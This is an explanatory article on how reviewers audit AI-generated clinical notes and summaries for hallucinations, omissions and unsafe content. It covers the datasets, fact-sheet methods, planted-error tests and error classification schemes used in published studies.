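# Error audits of AI-generated clinical text: hallucinations, omissions and unsafe summaries

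## What an error audit of clinical text is

In an error audit of clinical text, reviewers check a document that a language model has written about a patient against the record of what happened, then classify, grade and count the errors. Language models (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) now draft clinic notes, summaries of hospital stays, and letters reworded so that patients can follow them, usually on the understanding that a clinician will read and correct the draft before anyone relies on it. Audits are used to find out how much needs correcting and what could happen to the patient if the errors remain.

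Many researchers have tested how well models summarise medical records, but far fewer have studied how the mistakes could harm patients. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for this kind of research, reports that only one of the 30 studies in a scoping review by Bednarczyk and colleagues analysed the risk to patients.

### The texts and how a model produces them

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. It typically transcribes the recording and passes the transcript to a language model with instructions and a template. The template is often the SOAP note, which covers what the patient reports (subjective), what the clinician observes or measures (objective), the assessment and the plan. The physician then signs the draft, with or without editing it. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening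 Generative AI*, followed 31 physicians through a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis. In the 960 drafts with editing data, the physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 drafts unchanged.

For an emergency department summary, the model works from written notes rather than speech. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 an emergency physician's full note on a visit and told them to write a discharge summary using only what the note contained. The notes typically had about 800 words and GPT-4's summaries 235.

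A hospital discharge summary covers a whole stay, so much of the engineering goes into assembling the input. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline built around GPT-4 for a group of five hospitals in northwest London. The pipeline collects the notes filed under one admission, strips out the formatting, drops entries that the team's physicians thought uninformative, such as some nursing notes, and sets aside any discharge summary a clinician had already written. It then joins the remaining notes in chronological order. If the result exceeds the model's limit of 128,000 tokens (word fragments), the pipeline cuts the text into five overlapping pieces and has GPT-4 remove duplicated information from each. GPT-4 then uses a template and worked examples to write the two sections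 the team wanted, the clinical summary and the plan. Information can be lost at each of these steps. Other teams generate only the "brief hospital course", the narrative part of the summary, as *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* does for heart surgery patients.

Patient-facing rewrites start from a finished document. American law now gives patients access to their clinical notes, which are full of jargon and abbreviations, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language* cites studies in which up to 88% of discharge instructions were unreadable for the people they were written for. Researchers therefore give a model a discharge letter and ask it for a plain-language version. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* aimed to put diagnoses, treatments and follow-up instructions into words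 that patients of any educational level could understand. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes an evaluation in which the rewrites were easier to read, but clinicians found factual inaccuracies, omissions and possible safety problems in them. Patients are less likely than physicians to notice such errors.

### The basic terms

Reviewers check the text against the source record, which is the transcript or recording of the consultation for a scribe's note and the patient's chart for a summary. Some researchers instead use a reference note, a note that a clinician wrote about the same encounter.

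A hallucination is content in the generated text that the source record does not support. One of the GPT-4 summaries that Williams and colleagues examined listed follow-up with rheumatology and neurology, though the physician's note mentioned neither. This hallucination is also a fabrication, which is invented content wholly absent from the record. Fabrications can look routine. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran consultations through three commercial scribes. In one telephone call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet one scribe's note of the call has a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash.

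Commission error is the wider term. It covers any error in what the text says, including a real detail that the model has altered or put in the wrong place. At Davis, a scribe recorded an anxiety medication as the patient's when it was the spouse's. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, report a chart summary that changed the severity of a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. (Their table has "severe" becoming "moderate" and their discussion has it the other way round, which is unfortunate, since the two mistakes would push a physician in opposite directions.)

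An omission is information in the source record that the text should have included but didn't. Another GPT-4 summary in the study by Williams and colleagues left out a concern about a Tylenol overdose. Omissions are hard to identify because a 235-word summary has to leave out most of an 800-word note, and somebody must decide which of the missing parts mattered.

An unsafe summary is one that, judged as a whole, could lead to harmful care if someone relied on it. In one of the emergency department cases, de-identification had blanked out part of the physician's note. GPT-4 filled the gap with a diagnosis of vertigo probably caused by a stroke, but the patient had a migraine. An emergency physician graded the error 6 on a scale from 0 to 7, for potential severe and permanent harm, which would seem to make any summary containing it unsafe.

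There is no common threshold for calling a text unsafe, though. Taylor and colleagues asked physicians to grade errors from 0 to 5 and singled out the 19 of 356 notes (5.3%) with an error graded 4 or 5. Carenzo and colleagues based their main measure on whether resident physicians would sign their name to the summary, not on individual errors. In the nine cases held back for the final test, the residents said yes to three summaries, yes with minor changes to five, and no to one. Readers therefore need to know which question the reviewers answered to interpret a percentage of "unsafe" texts.

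### Two alternatives to an audit: ROUGE and PDQI-9

Reading every text against its source record is slow and expensive, and many evaluations use a cheaper measure. One option is to have a computer count shared words. Chin-Yew Lin introduced the best-known family of such measures in *ROUGE* (2004), which compares a machine-written summary with one or more written by people. The simplest version, ROUGE-N, takes every run of N consecutive words in the human summary and computes

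ROUGE-N = (runs that also occur in the machine's summary) ÷ (all runs in the human summary).

Suppose the clinician wrote "The patient has no history of diabetes". The summary "The patient has a history of diabetes" matches six of the seven single words and scores 0.86, while "Never diabetic" scores zero, so the dangerous error scores much higher than the accurate statement. Low scores can still help locate errors. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* used low values of ROUGE-L, a variant based on the longest sequence of words that the two texts share, to pick out suspect discharge instructions, which were then read for omissions and hallucinations.

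The other option is to have clinicians rate each note on a quality scale. The usual choice is PDQI-9, the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, which was designed in 2012 for notes written by physicians. As *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* describes it, a rater scores the note from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely") on whether it is accurate, thorough, current, useful, well organized, easy to follow, concise and free of contradictions, and whether it pulls the information together rather than just listing it. The total runs from 9 to 45, and *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* scored GPT-4's notes this way. Only "accurate" and "thorough" directly cover commission errors and omissions. A note with 4 for accuracy and 5 for everything else gets 44 out of 45, whether its one mistake is the name of a clinic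 or the dose of a drug. Raters may not agree on the scores either. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Walker and colleagues in which two sets of ratings of 220 emergency department notes had a correlation of only 0.07. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) adapts the scale to summaries by language models and adds an item on whether each assertion carries a correct citation. The adapted scale still produces scores from 1 to 5 for the whole note rather than a list of errors.

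### The steps of an audit

Audits differ a great deal in their details, but the people who run them all have to make roughly the same decisions.

1. Sample the texts. Williams and colleagues drew 100 visits at random from 202,059. The Davis physicians rated 356 of their own 7,545 drafts, and most of them rated fewer than the organisers had asked for.
2. Fix the source record. The reviewers for Fox and colleagues had the full transcript. The Davis physicians relied on their memory of the visit, typically about four hours afterwards.
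3. Choose the unit, which can be the whole text, a section, a sentence or a single fact. This settles what any later percentage is a percentage of.
4. Find suspected errors. A suspected error is a candidate. It becomes a verified finding if it passes review, under a rule (the review standard) that tells reviewers when a suspicion counts as an error. The gap can be enormous: Fox and colleagues used language models to propose 13,678 candidates in 565 scribe notes, and 618 survived their filter and review.
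5. Classify each error, at least into commission errors and omissions.
6. Grade the harm. A severity grade is a reviewer's rating of what the error could do if nobody corrected it.
7. Count. The result may be a share of sentences or facts in error, or a note-level rate, meaning the share of texts with at least one error.

### One audit from start to finish

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports what Fox and colleagues call the largest sentence-level annotation of notes written by language models. All of the paper's authors worked for Tortus AI, a scribe vendor, and the first prompts they tested came from the company's product.

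The sample came from PriMock57, a public set of 57 mock primary-care consultations between British clinicians and actors playing patients. Each of 18 configurations, which differed in the prompt or the sequence of processing steps, was run on 25 transcripts, producing 450 notes in total. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the results are now out of date.

The sample is also less uniform than that description suggests. According to the paper's methods section, clinicians wrote the notes in the seventeenth configuration for comparison. The eighteenth used ACI-Bench, a different public set of consultations. In the fifteenth, the team fed in a deliberately bad note to see whether a second pass by the model could repair it. The pooled figures therefore describe a development programme, including its failed experiments, more than any product a clinic could have bought.

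The source record was the transcript and the unit was the sentence. The team recruited 50 doctors, paid them £5 a note, and admitted them only after they had correctly answered a questionnaire about the task. Two doctors reviewed each note. They first looked for evidence in the transcript for every sentence of the note, and counted a sentence without evidence as a hallucination. They then checked whether each sentence of the transcript was clinically relevant, and counted a relevant sentence missing from the note as an omission. The software highlighted the closest matches in the other document. When the two doctors disagreed, a senior clinician with more than 20 years of experience decided. The senior reviewers belonged to the company's internal team, so the vendor made the final decision on disputed errors.

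The reviewers sorted hallucinations into four types, of which fabrication was the most common. They graded an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and as minor otherwise. The major errors were then classified using a more detailed harm table, modelled on the rules for medical devices.

| | Sentences checked | Errors | Rate | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
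| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 | 1.47% | 84 (44%) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 (16.7%) |

These two rates can't be compared directly because they have different denominators. The 49,590 includes all the greetings, half-sentences and "okay"s in the transcripts, which no sensible note would contain. The reviewers marked nine omissions for every hallucination. Asgari and colleagues emphasise that hallucinations are the more dangerous class, and a single hallucination was more likely to be major (44%, against 16.7% for omissions). But the notes had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a clinician who checked the drafts only for invented content would have missed most of the major errors.

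Comparing the 1.47% with rates from other studies also requires care. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates, with this figure at the low end. At least some of that gap comes from differences in units. The 1.47% is a share of sentences, and the same rate is compatible with very different shares of notes. The share of notes with a hallucination would be 42% of the 450 if no note contained more than one of the 191 hallucinated sentences, and far lower if those sentences were clustered in a few notes.

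## Choosing the texts and the record they are checked against

Asgari and colleagues could run the same consultations through successive versions of their system because the patients were actors and the transcripts already existed. The physicians at Davis audited real visits, each documented by only one AI scribe. If another scribe had done better at a different hospital, it would have been unclear whether the software was better or the visits were simpler.

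Staged encounters remove that doubt. Fox and colleagues put the same 142 consultations through three AI scribes, and anyone who has the recordings can play them again when a vendor updates its software. When an encounter is scripted, whoever wrote it also knows what is true in it. But staged encounters are less realistic, which can raise the error rate as well as lower it. The three scribes had no patient record to draw on, and some of their notes contained an invented name, sex or event date. Excluding the invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with a verified failure from 31.3% to 24.8%. A scribe connected to a clinic's records would presumably avoid most of those errors.

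Recordings of real visits would combine the advantages, but clinics rarely make them and can't easily share them. *ACI-BENCH* (Yim, Fu and colleagues, 2023) lists several private collections, the largest of which holds about 802,000 real conversations with their notes. Outside researchers can't use it, so they have to rely on role-played visits.

### PriMock57, ACI-Bench and MIMIC

Asgari and colleagues used the same two public collections of role-played visits as Fox and colleagues. *PriMock57* (Papadopoulos Korfiatis, Sarac and colleagues, 2022) describes one of these, recorded over five days with seven clinicians and 57 actors. Each actor studied a card listing symptoms and medical history, then spoke to a clinician by mobile phone from an office with background noise. The calls lasted nine minutes on average. The clinicians wrote a note after each call and transcribers typed out the recordings,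 so an auditor has the audio, a transcript and a clinician's note.

ACI-Bench has 207 American visits, originally made for marketing demonstrations. In some, the doctor gives orders to a virtual assistant or dictates to a scribe, while in others doctor and patient just talk. An automatic system drafted the notes and experts rewrote them. To make the notes realistic, the original team added details nobody mentions in the conversation, such as a blood pressure reading. Yim and colleagues had annotators mark these additions for deletion but deliberately kept some, such as patients' names and ages, because removing them would have damaged the note.

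The ACI-Bench paper also compared 20 of its visits with 163 real ones from family medicine. The real notes were longer, and annotators could link only 84% of their sentences to something in the conversation, against 95% in ACI-Bench. Some of the unlinked sentences are just headings, but others contain information that has no basis in the conversation. In a real clinic, much of this information could be correct because the clinician took it from the chart, but an auditor who accepts only the transcript as evidence would call it hallucination.

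For hospital summaries, the usual source is MIMIC, a family of databases containing de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *A dataset and benchmark for hospital course summarization* (2024) describes a dataset drawn from 331,794 MIMIC discharge summaries, in which a model has to write the "brief hospital course". *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) explains that the input is the finished discharge summary with the hospital-course section removed. A clinician has therefore already sorted through the chart and written up most of the results. An audit on this dataset can show how well a model condenses an organized document, but not how well it summarizes a week of raw notes.

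### Reference notes as an answer key

PriMock57 and ACI-Bench both include a human note for every visit, which could be used to mark the scribe's note. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the companion paper to their census, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked whether the human notes were good enough for this. They had a language model compare each usable note with its transcript, 53 from PriMock57 and 45 from ACI-Bench. All 98 had at least one material discrepancy, meaning one that could change how the patient is understood or managed. The mean was 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench. In one case, the clinician's "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis.

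The 100% figure is partly due to a strict checker, and the authors build evaluation tools commercially. They also point out that PriMock57's notes are deliberately terse, which inflates the count of missing facts. Excluding missing facts, there are still 4.8 material discrepancies per note in PriMock57 and 3.0 in ACI-Bench, all of them errors, unsupported statements or guesses stated as certainties.

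These mistakes distort an audit in both directions. If the clinician forgot to write down an allergy, a scribe that records it appears to have hallucinated, and the audit misses the omission if the scribe leaves it out too.

Hospital data have the same problem. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) treats the hospital course in MIMIC-III, an older version of the database, as the reference and all the earlier notes from the stay as the source. Software found only 60% of the references' diagnoses, drugs, procedures and tests in the source notes. One reference describes a patient receiving Robitussin with codeine for her cough, but the matching source passage mentions the cough and neither medicine.

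A detail in a clinician's summary that is missing from MIMIC-III was not necessarily made up. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the dataset has intensive care notes and radiology and cardiology reports, but no notes from other wards or outpatient clinics. The clinicians who wrote the summaries could read those missing notes and talk to the patient. Access to a private dataset may not help much. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (Adams, 2024) built one from 109,000 hospitalisations, and an earlier analysis of a private corpus by Adams and colleagues also found very noisy references.

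An answer key written by people can work well when the text is a form with fixed fields. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026), pharmacists filled in 2,160 fields about patients and their medicines. A second pharmacist queried 45 of the entries, and a third reviewer changed only 11.

### Building a fact sheet

For free text, auditors can instead build the answer key from the transcript. Fox and colleagues do this in five steps, using a fact sheet.

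1. **Extract.** A language model reads the transcript, without seeing any note, and lists the facts that a complete note must contain. Each item is a single fact with a supporting quotation, and anything ambiguous in the conversation has to stay ambiguous on the sheet. The model also lists false claims that a scribe could plausibly make.
2. **Criticise.** Three more model calls look for faults. One checks that the transcript supports every item, another looks for trivia and for important facts that are missing, and the last looks for information that can't have come from the transcript.
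3. **Revise once.** If a material fault survives the revision, the team discards the sheet.
4. **Test against known facts.** The team had written 30 of the consultations themselves, each with its own list of facts. They ran the extraction on these without showing the model the lists. The 27 sheets that passed the critics contained 646 of the 650 listed facts (99.4%). The extraction also turned up 13 facts that the human authors had missed.
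5. **Trim.** The extracted sheets averaged 42.4 required facts against 24.1 on the human lists, and a longer list makes every note look less complete. A further pass therefore kept only core facts, those without which a competent clinician would consider the note deficient. This left an average of 24.8 for PriMock57 and 29.0 for ACI-Bench.

The 99.4% comes from dialogues composed in writing, which are easier to read than real speech. On PriMock57, the first version of the method failed for 19 of the 57 consultations, in part because the model turned garbled passages into confident statements of fact. Fox and colleagues blame speech-recognition errors, which is odd because people typed the PriMock57 transcripts. Better instructions and the removal of a stray header containing the actor's prompt reduced the failures to 11. The team then began deleting disputed items from the list of false claims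 instead of discarding the whole sheet, which reduced the failures to four.

The sheets also lack an outside check. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether independent clinicians would agree that a note missing one of these facts is a documentation failure.

### Transcripts, recordings and video

Any mistakes in the transcript carry over into the fact sheet. In ACI-Bench, speech-recognition software turned "hydronephrosis", a swelling of the kidney, into "high flow nephrosis". A note that repeated the phrase would match the transcript, so an auditor needs the recording or a human-corrected transcript to catch the error. For part of the collection, Yim and colleagues supply both raw and corrected versions of the automatic transcripts. A team can generate notes from each version to see how many of the errors come from speech recognition.

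Speech recognition used to make many errors. The best of the six systems that Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues tested in 2022 made about 31 errors per 100 words, and it did worse on patients' speech than on clinicians'. These errors also matter when comparing products. In the census by Fox and colleagues, one scribe received transcripts while the other two received audio, so only those two could make speech recognition errors.

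An interpreted conversation has two versions, one in each language. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) wrote five scenarios in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreter mistakes in total. Three medical students acted them out, and the team ran the recordings through two commercial scribes in August 2025. One scribe carried 11 of the mistakes (55%) into its notes and the other carried 12 (60%). In one scenario, someone reports an itchy throat, the interpreter says it burns, and both notes record burning. An auditor who checked only the English half of the conversation would miss this error in both notes.

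The scribes did much worse with the interpreter's mistakes in translating the patient's words (8 and 10 out of 10) than the clinician's (3 and 2 out of 10). Sometimes a scribe included details the interpreter had left out. One note mentioned a child's wheezing, apparently taken from the original Spanish.

Other cases depend on which version the auditor treats as the truth. In one, the clinician recommends Tylenol every six hours, but the interpreter tells the patient every four. Both notes record six, and Rabotin and colleagues counted this as no error carried over because it matches what the clinician said. But the patient heard a different instruction, and nobody reading the notes would know. In another case, the interpreter drops the clinician's question about black stools, yet both notes record that the patient denied having them. The team counted this as the interpreter's error carried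 over. If they had excluded such unsupported denials, the rates would have been 45% and 55%. With only 20 planted mistakes, each such decision moves the rate by five points.

Audio recordings miss information that is never spoken. In the study by Menz and colleagues, pharmacists used camera glasses to record simulated interviews about patients' medicines. The researchers then gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro either the full video or only the sound. It filled in 98% of the fields correctly with video and 81% with sound alone. The difference was mostly omissions, which rose from 10 to 358. Accuracy for the strength and form of each medicine fell from 97% to 28%, presumably because these details were printed on the box and often nobody read them out.

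If Menz and colleagues had checked the notes against the audio, many of those 358 omissions would not have counted as errors, because the missing information wasn't in the audio. Audits that check ordinary scribes against transcripts miss omissions of this kind. The gap may be smaller in a real clinic, because the researchers had refined their instructions to the model on video recordings only, and every simulated patient had brought the packages.

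### Long charts

For a hospital stay, the auditor first has to decide what counts as the record. Stays in the MIMIC-III data have an average of 29 notes before the discharge summary, and real systems may not pass all of them to the model. The pipeline that Carenzo and colleagues built dropped some nursing notes before sending the rest to GPT-4. If one of the dropped notes was the only one to mention a fall, a summary without the fall would have an omission when checked against the full chart, but not when checked against the text that GPT-4 received.

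I would not want an audit to report only one of these.

From the first answer, a hospital learns whether the system loses important information. From the second, the engineers learn whether the model or an earlier step caused the loss. The second answer requires the exact input that the model received. The auditor also needs a cut-off time, so that the summary isn't marked down for leaving out notes filed after it was written.

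The opposite mistake is to check a text against too much of the record. Chung and colleagues had a model write summaries from the notes of one admission and built an automatic checker to compare them with the chart. The checker agreed more closely with clinicians when it could search the patient's whole record instead of just that admission. Searching the whole record makes sense for deciding whether a statement is true, but it could also pass a guess that the model's source notes didn't support if an older note happened to confirm it.

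Charts also contain errors. Chung and colleagues mention misdiagnoses and outdated text that clinicians have copied forward, and correcting an error in a later note doesn't remove it from the earlier one. A summary that repeats the error therefore has support in the record. The chart of a patient who is new to the hospital may also omit things that everyone involved knows. Chung and colleagues therefore give statements that the chart doesn't address a separate label from those it contradicts or only partly supports.

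### Planted traps and injected errors

Some auditors add difficult details to the consultation to see how a scribe handles them. Fox and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios containing details that scribes tend to get wrong. The danger is that an auditor can produce almost any error rate by adding enough of these details.

To check whether the traps raised the number of errors, one author wrote ten more scenarios without knowing what the traps were. Notes from the trapped scenarios had 0.475 verified findings each, against 0.297 for the others. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.17 to 0.52, so the traps may have had no effect or may have added half a finding per note. Excluding everything the team wrote is a more convincing check. On the public recordings alone, 150 of 408 notes (36.8%) had a verified failure, compared with 31.3% overall, so the traps did not inflate the overall rate.

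The interpreter study's 55% and 60% are the shares of planted mistakes that reached the note, so they don't measure how often notes of interpreted visits are wrong.

Inserting errors into a finished note tests the reviewer rather than the scribe. For their companion paper, Fox and colleagues used the fact sheets to repair the reference notes, then made 500 altered copies with one known error each. Of these, 298 are missing a fact and 202 have something added or changed. Removing facts was difficult because 32% of the facts in the repaired notes appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to completely remove a fact, only 71 passed the checks, which required that the fact was gone, nothing else had been removed with it and the note still read naturally.

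A reviewer who finds injected errors may still miss real ones. In *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (2025), researchers instead removed facts from the conversation to induce unsupported content in the summary. A detector's performance on these cases did not reliably predict its performance on naturally occurring hallucinations. Teams that use injected errors should also test their reviewers on mistakes a scribe has actually made, and exclude the altered notes from the error rate.

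## Classifying fabricated, altered and misplaced content

Reviewers who compare a text with its source record need names for the mistakes they find. Some teams read a batch of texts without a list of error types, describe each mistake, and then sort the descriptions into groups. Qualitative researchers call the describing step open coding. Other teams start from texts that already look suspicious, or from complaints by people who use the texts.

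### Categories found by reading

In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026) applied open coding to 63 notes by 19 psychiatrists at a hospital in Brandenburg, Germany. They translated the notes into English and had GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, rewrite them in readable, empathetic language for the patients. Three psychiatrists compared the rewrites with the originals and agreed on five categories of error after several rounds of discussion.

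| Category | Psychiatrist's note | Rewrite for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical misinterpretation | "No suicidality" | The patient does not express any suicidal thoughts |
| Attribution | The patient finds it hard to set boundaries with their mother | The patient's father finds it hard |
| Content distortion | The family doctor is going on vacation | The vacation "may impact their ongoing care" |
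| Abbreviation and terminology | Prescription for escitalopram 20 mg, "n3" (a package size) | Escitalopram 20 mg, three times a day |
| Structure and syntax | "no more taking Paracetamol", in a passage about self-harm | The patient is no longer taking paracetamol |

Anyone who followed the escitalopram rewrite would take 60 mg of the antidepressant a day, when the usual maximum is 20 mg. The error in the paracetamol rewrite is harder to catch because every word is correct. The patient had been taking paracetamol to self-harm and had stopped, but the new sentence reads as though they had stopped taking a prescribed medicine.

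The psychiatrists found no omissions. They credit a prompt that stressed keeping all the content, although the prompt printed in the paper includes an instruction not to add content but none to keep all of it. The notes were also short, averaging 88 words, and the rewrites were about 39% longer, so there was little need to drop anything. The result also depends on the error categories, because the team defined content distortion as additions or removals that change the meaning, which covers some omissions. "No suicidality" rules out suicidal intentions and behaviour as well as thoughts, so another team could have called that error an omission.

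The team chose notes that differed in length, structure and the writer's seniority. This makes unusual errors more likely to appear, but a clinic's ordinary notes wouldn't have the same mix. The psychiatrists also counted the errors in 20 randomly selected rewrites, and they warn that the counts describe only those notes. Their agreement on these notes was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64, just under the usual minimum of 0.67. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

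*Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* described errors that could endanger patients, using cases hand-picked from discharge instructions with low ROUGE-L scores. In one case, the patient had come in with vertigo, but the generated instructions described worsening aphasia (loss of language) in a man with heart disease. The researchers gave no frequencies because, they explained, such errors are hard to label reliably.

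One of their labels illustrates the difficulty. A second model's instructions for the vertigo patient mentioned Valium, and the team counted this as a hallucination because the physician's instructions didn't include it. But the model had worked from the rest of the discharge summary, which may have listed the drug.

### Categories found in complaints

Suki, which sells an AI scribe, collects ratings and comments from the clinicians who use it. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) sorted a year of this feedback, with 10,801 rated notes and 3,496 comments, and focused on the 480 users who had left an unfavourable comment. With each user weighted equally, about 10% of the complaints were about content in the wrong section of the note. The team's keyword search couldn't classify 64.5% of the complaints, so it may have missed whole categories.

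"Wrong section" covers several different problems. Suppose a treatment recommendation appears in the history. If the plan contains it too, the note has a duplicate, and if the plan doesn't, the plan has an omission. Gupta and colleagues therefore replaced the complaint with four narrower questions:

- Does the history contain a plan or a firm diagnosis?
- Does the assessment and plan contain the patient's history?
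- Does the physical examination contain symptoms that the patient reported?
- Does the physical examination contain test results?

Each question has its own rules for what is acceptable. The team also excluded matters of preference, since some clinicians ask for the plan to go in the history.

The narrower wording matters because it allows content that the broad complaint would flag. When the team gave the broad complaint to an LLM judge (a language model prompted to find errors in another model's text), the judge flagged 28 of 40 unaltered reference notes from ACI-Bench, and half of its flags concerned such content. However, the four questions don't cover confusion between the assessment and the plan, because they all treat these as one section. Clinicians had marked misplaced sentences in the same 40 notes, and 32 of the 46 that the team analysed involved this confusion.

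Patients notice different mistakes because they know what they said and which medicines they take. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, started studying AI scribes after patients reported errors in their records. Its report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), combines a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults with 44 stories that people volunteered. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes several of the cases, drawing on a Guardian report. One scribe turned "null demyelination" into demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. Another replaced a drug with a similarly named one. A third recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

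Some of the complaints would be hard to confirm from a recording. A person with a communication disability told Healthwatch that the AI's notes didn't reflect what they had meant to say. An auditor who compared those notes with a transcript might find nothing wrong.

None of this work can measure how common errors are. Nobody knows how many scribed consultations the 44 stories came from, and few patients can report a scribe's mistake. Of the 2,795 poll respondents who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were unaware of an AI scribe being used, either because none was used or because nobody had told them. Healthwatch considers it unclear whether scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians.

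Clinicians can be satisfied with inaccurate notes. According to Suki's automated checks, notes that users rated 5 out of 5 still left out about 21% of the facts discussed, and about 6% of their sentences lacked support. Complaints and hand-picked cases can show that a kind of error exists, but to measure how often it occurs, reviewers have to check a random sample that includes notes nobody complained about.

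### Two schemes with four classes

Many audits of scribes borrow an existing scheme. Hose and colleagues set out the most common one in *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI* (2025), which separates errors in what goes into a system from errors in what comes out. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, applied its four output classes to two commercial scribes and gave a definition and an example of each:

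- An omission leaves out key information. One physical examination didn't say which ear it was describing.
- An addition is inappropriate or irrelevant information that the model adds. A patient hadn't had a flare-up in a while, but the note said they were using medication for flare-ups.
- A wrong output is an incorrect statement, such as a note that links the contrast agent to the wrong test.
- Irrelevant or misplaced text is technically correct but doesn't suit the clinical context. One note dwelt on steroid injections that had no bearing on the visit.

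The word "irrelevant" appears in two of these definitions, so a true but irrelevant detail could go in either class. Taylor and colleagues have a separate class for "accidental inclusions", presumably to separate true details that don't belong in the note from invented ones. "Wrong output" is also very broad. It covers a wrong dose, a reported symptom recorded as absent, and an illness attributed to the wrong relative, and these errors may have quite different causes.

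Asgari and colleagues also use four classes, but only for hallucinations. A fabrication is information that the transcript doesn't support. A negation contradicts a clinically relevant fact. A causality error is speculation about the cause of a condition without explicit support, and a contextual error mixes unrelated topics.

Fabrication in this sense is almost as broad as hallucination. It would include both a wrong dose and an operation that never happened, though only the operation is wholly invented. Reviewers would usually not flag true text in the wrong section, because they checked whether the transcript supported each sentence, not whether the sentence was in the right place. Developers can write prompt instructions aimed at errors in the causality class. For example, one of the team's prompts told GPT-4 not to link a condition to a cause unless the physician had done so.

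### Finer mechanisms

Fox and colleagues keep the four broad classes as a top tier and put thirteen more specific mechanisms beneath them. These examples come from the three scribes in their census:

| Mechanism | In the consultation | In the note |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong person | The patient's maternal grandmother had cancer | The patient's mother had cancer |
| Invented timing | The pain "started yesterday" | A specific calendar date |
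| History written as examination | The patient took their temperature at home | 13.7°C, listed among the measured vital signs |
| Plan written as done | Reception still has to arrange an ECG | The ECG took place in clinic today |
| Possibility written as definite | The clinician offers a choice of two antibiotics | Two prescriptions |
| Wrong dose or value | Up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets, four times a day | 500 mg, up to four times a day |
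| Reversed meaning | The patient's knees are swollen and red | No swelling or redness |
| Fabrication | The clinician asks whether another doctor explained the risks of aspirin | The clinician explained the risks |

The scribes dated "yesterday" relative to the day the team played the recordings, so the test conditions caused some of the invented dates.

One phrase can contain more than one of these errors. The temperature is a patient's report put in the wrong place, and it is also impossible for a living person. Fox and colleagues searched separately for eleven of the mechanisms, so they could find the same mistake several times. Grouped one way, the 618 verified findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

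For a third tier, the team used software to group the findings by the similarity of their descriptions. It produced 17 groups, but other settings gave as many as 54. Many of the groups reflect what an error is about rather than how it arose. The largest, labelled omissions of allergies and medications, also includes an aspirin allergy that one scribe recorded when the patient's answer was inaudible. In a patient with chest pain, that fabrication could lead someone to withhold aspirin the patient needs.

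*CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors in hospital discharge summaries mainly by subject. Its seven types are wrong diagnoses, medications, test results, times and numerical values, plus reversed negations and invented facts. This makes it easy for a hospital to send all the medication errors to a pharmacist, but the types overlap. In the paper's examples, a blood glucose of 196 instead of 96 is a test result error, while a blood pressure of 180/120 instead of 120/80 is a numerical error. The overlap is less of a problem because a sentence can have several types.

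Radiology reports suit a scheme based on individual findings because they mostly list what is on the scan, where it is and how serious it looks. Reviewers can record a false finding (a fracture that isn't there), a wrong location (the left lung for the right) or a wrong severity (a large pleural effusion for a small one). They can also record an invented comparison, such as when a model writes that a shadow hasn't changed since the last scan but never received an earlier scan. Some of these categories are also useful for other documents. In the study by Kahl and colleagues, reviewers using this scheme would classify the chart summary that changed the severity of a patient's aortic stenosis as a wrong severity, whereas the four-class scheme would only let them call it a "wrong output".

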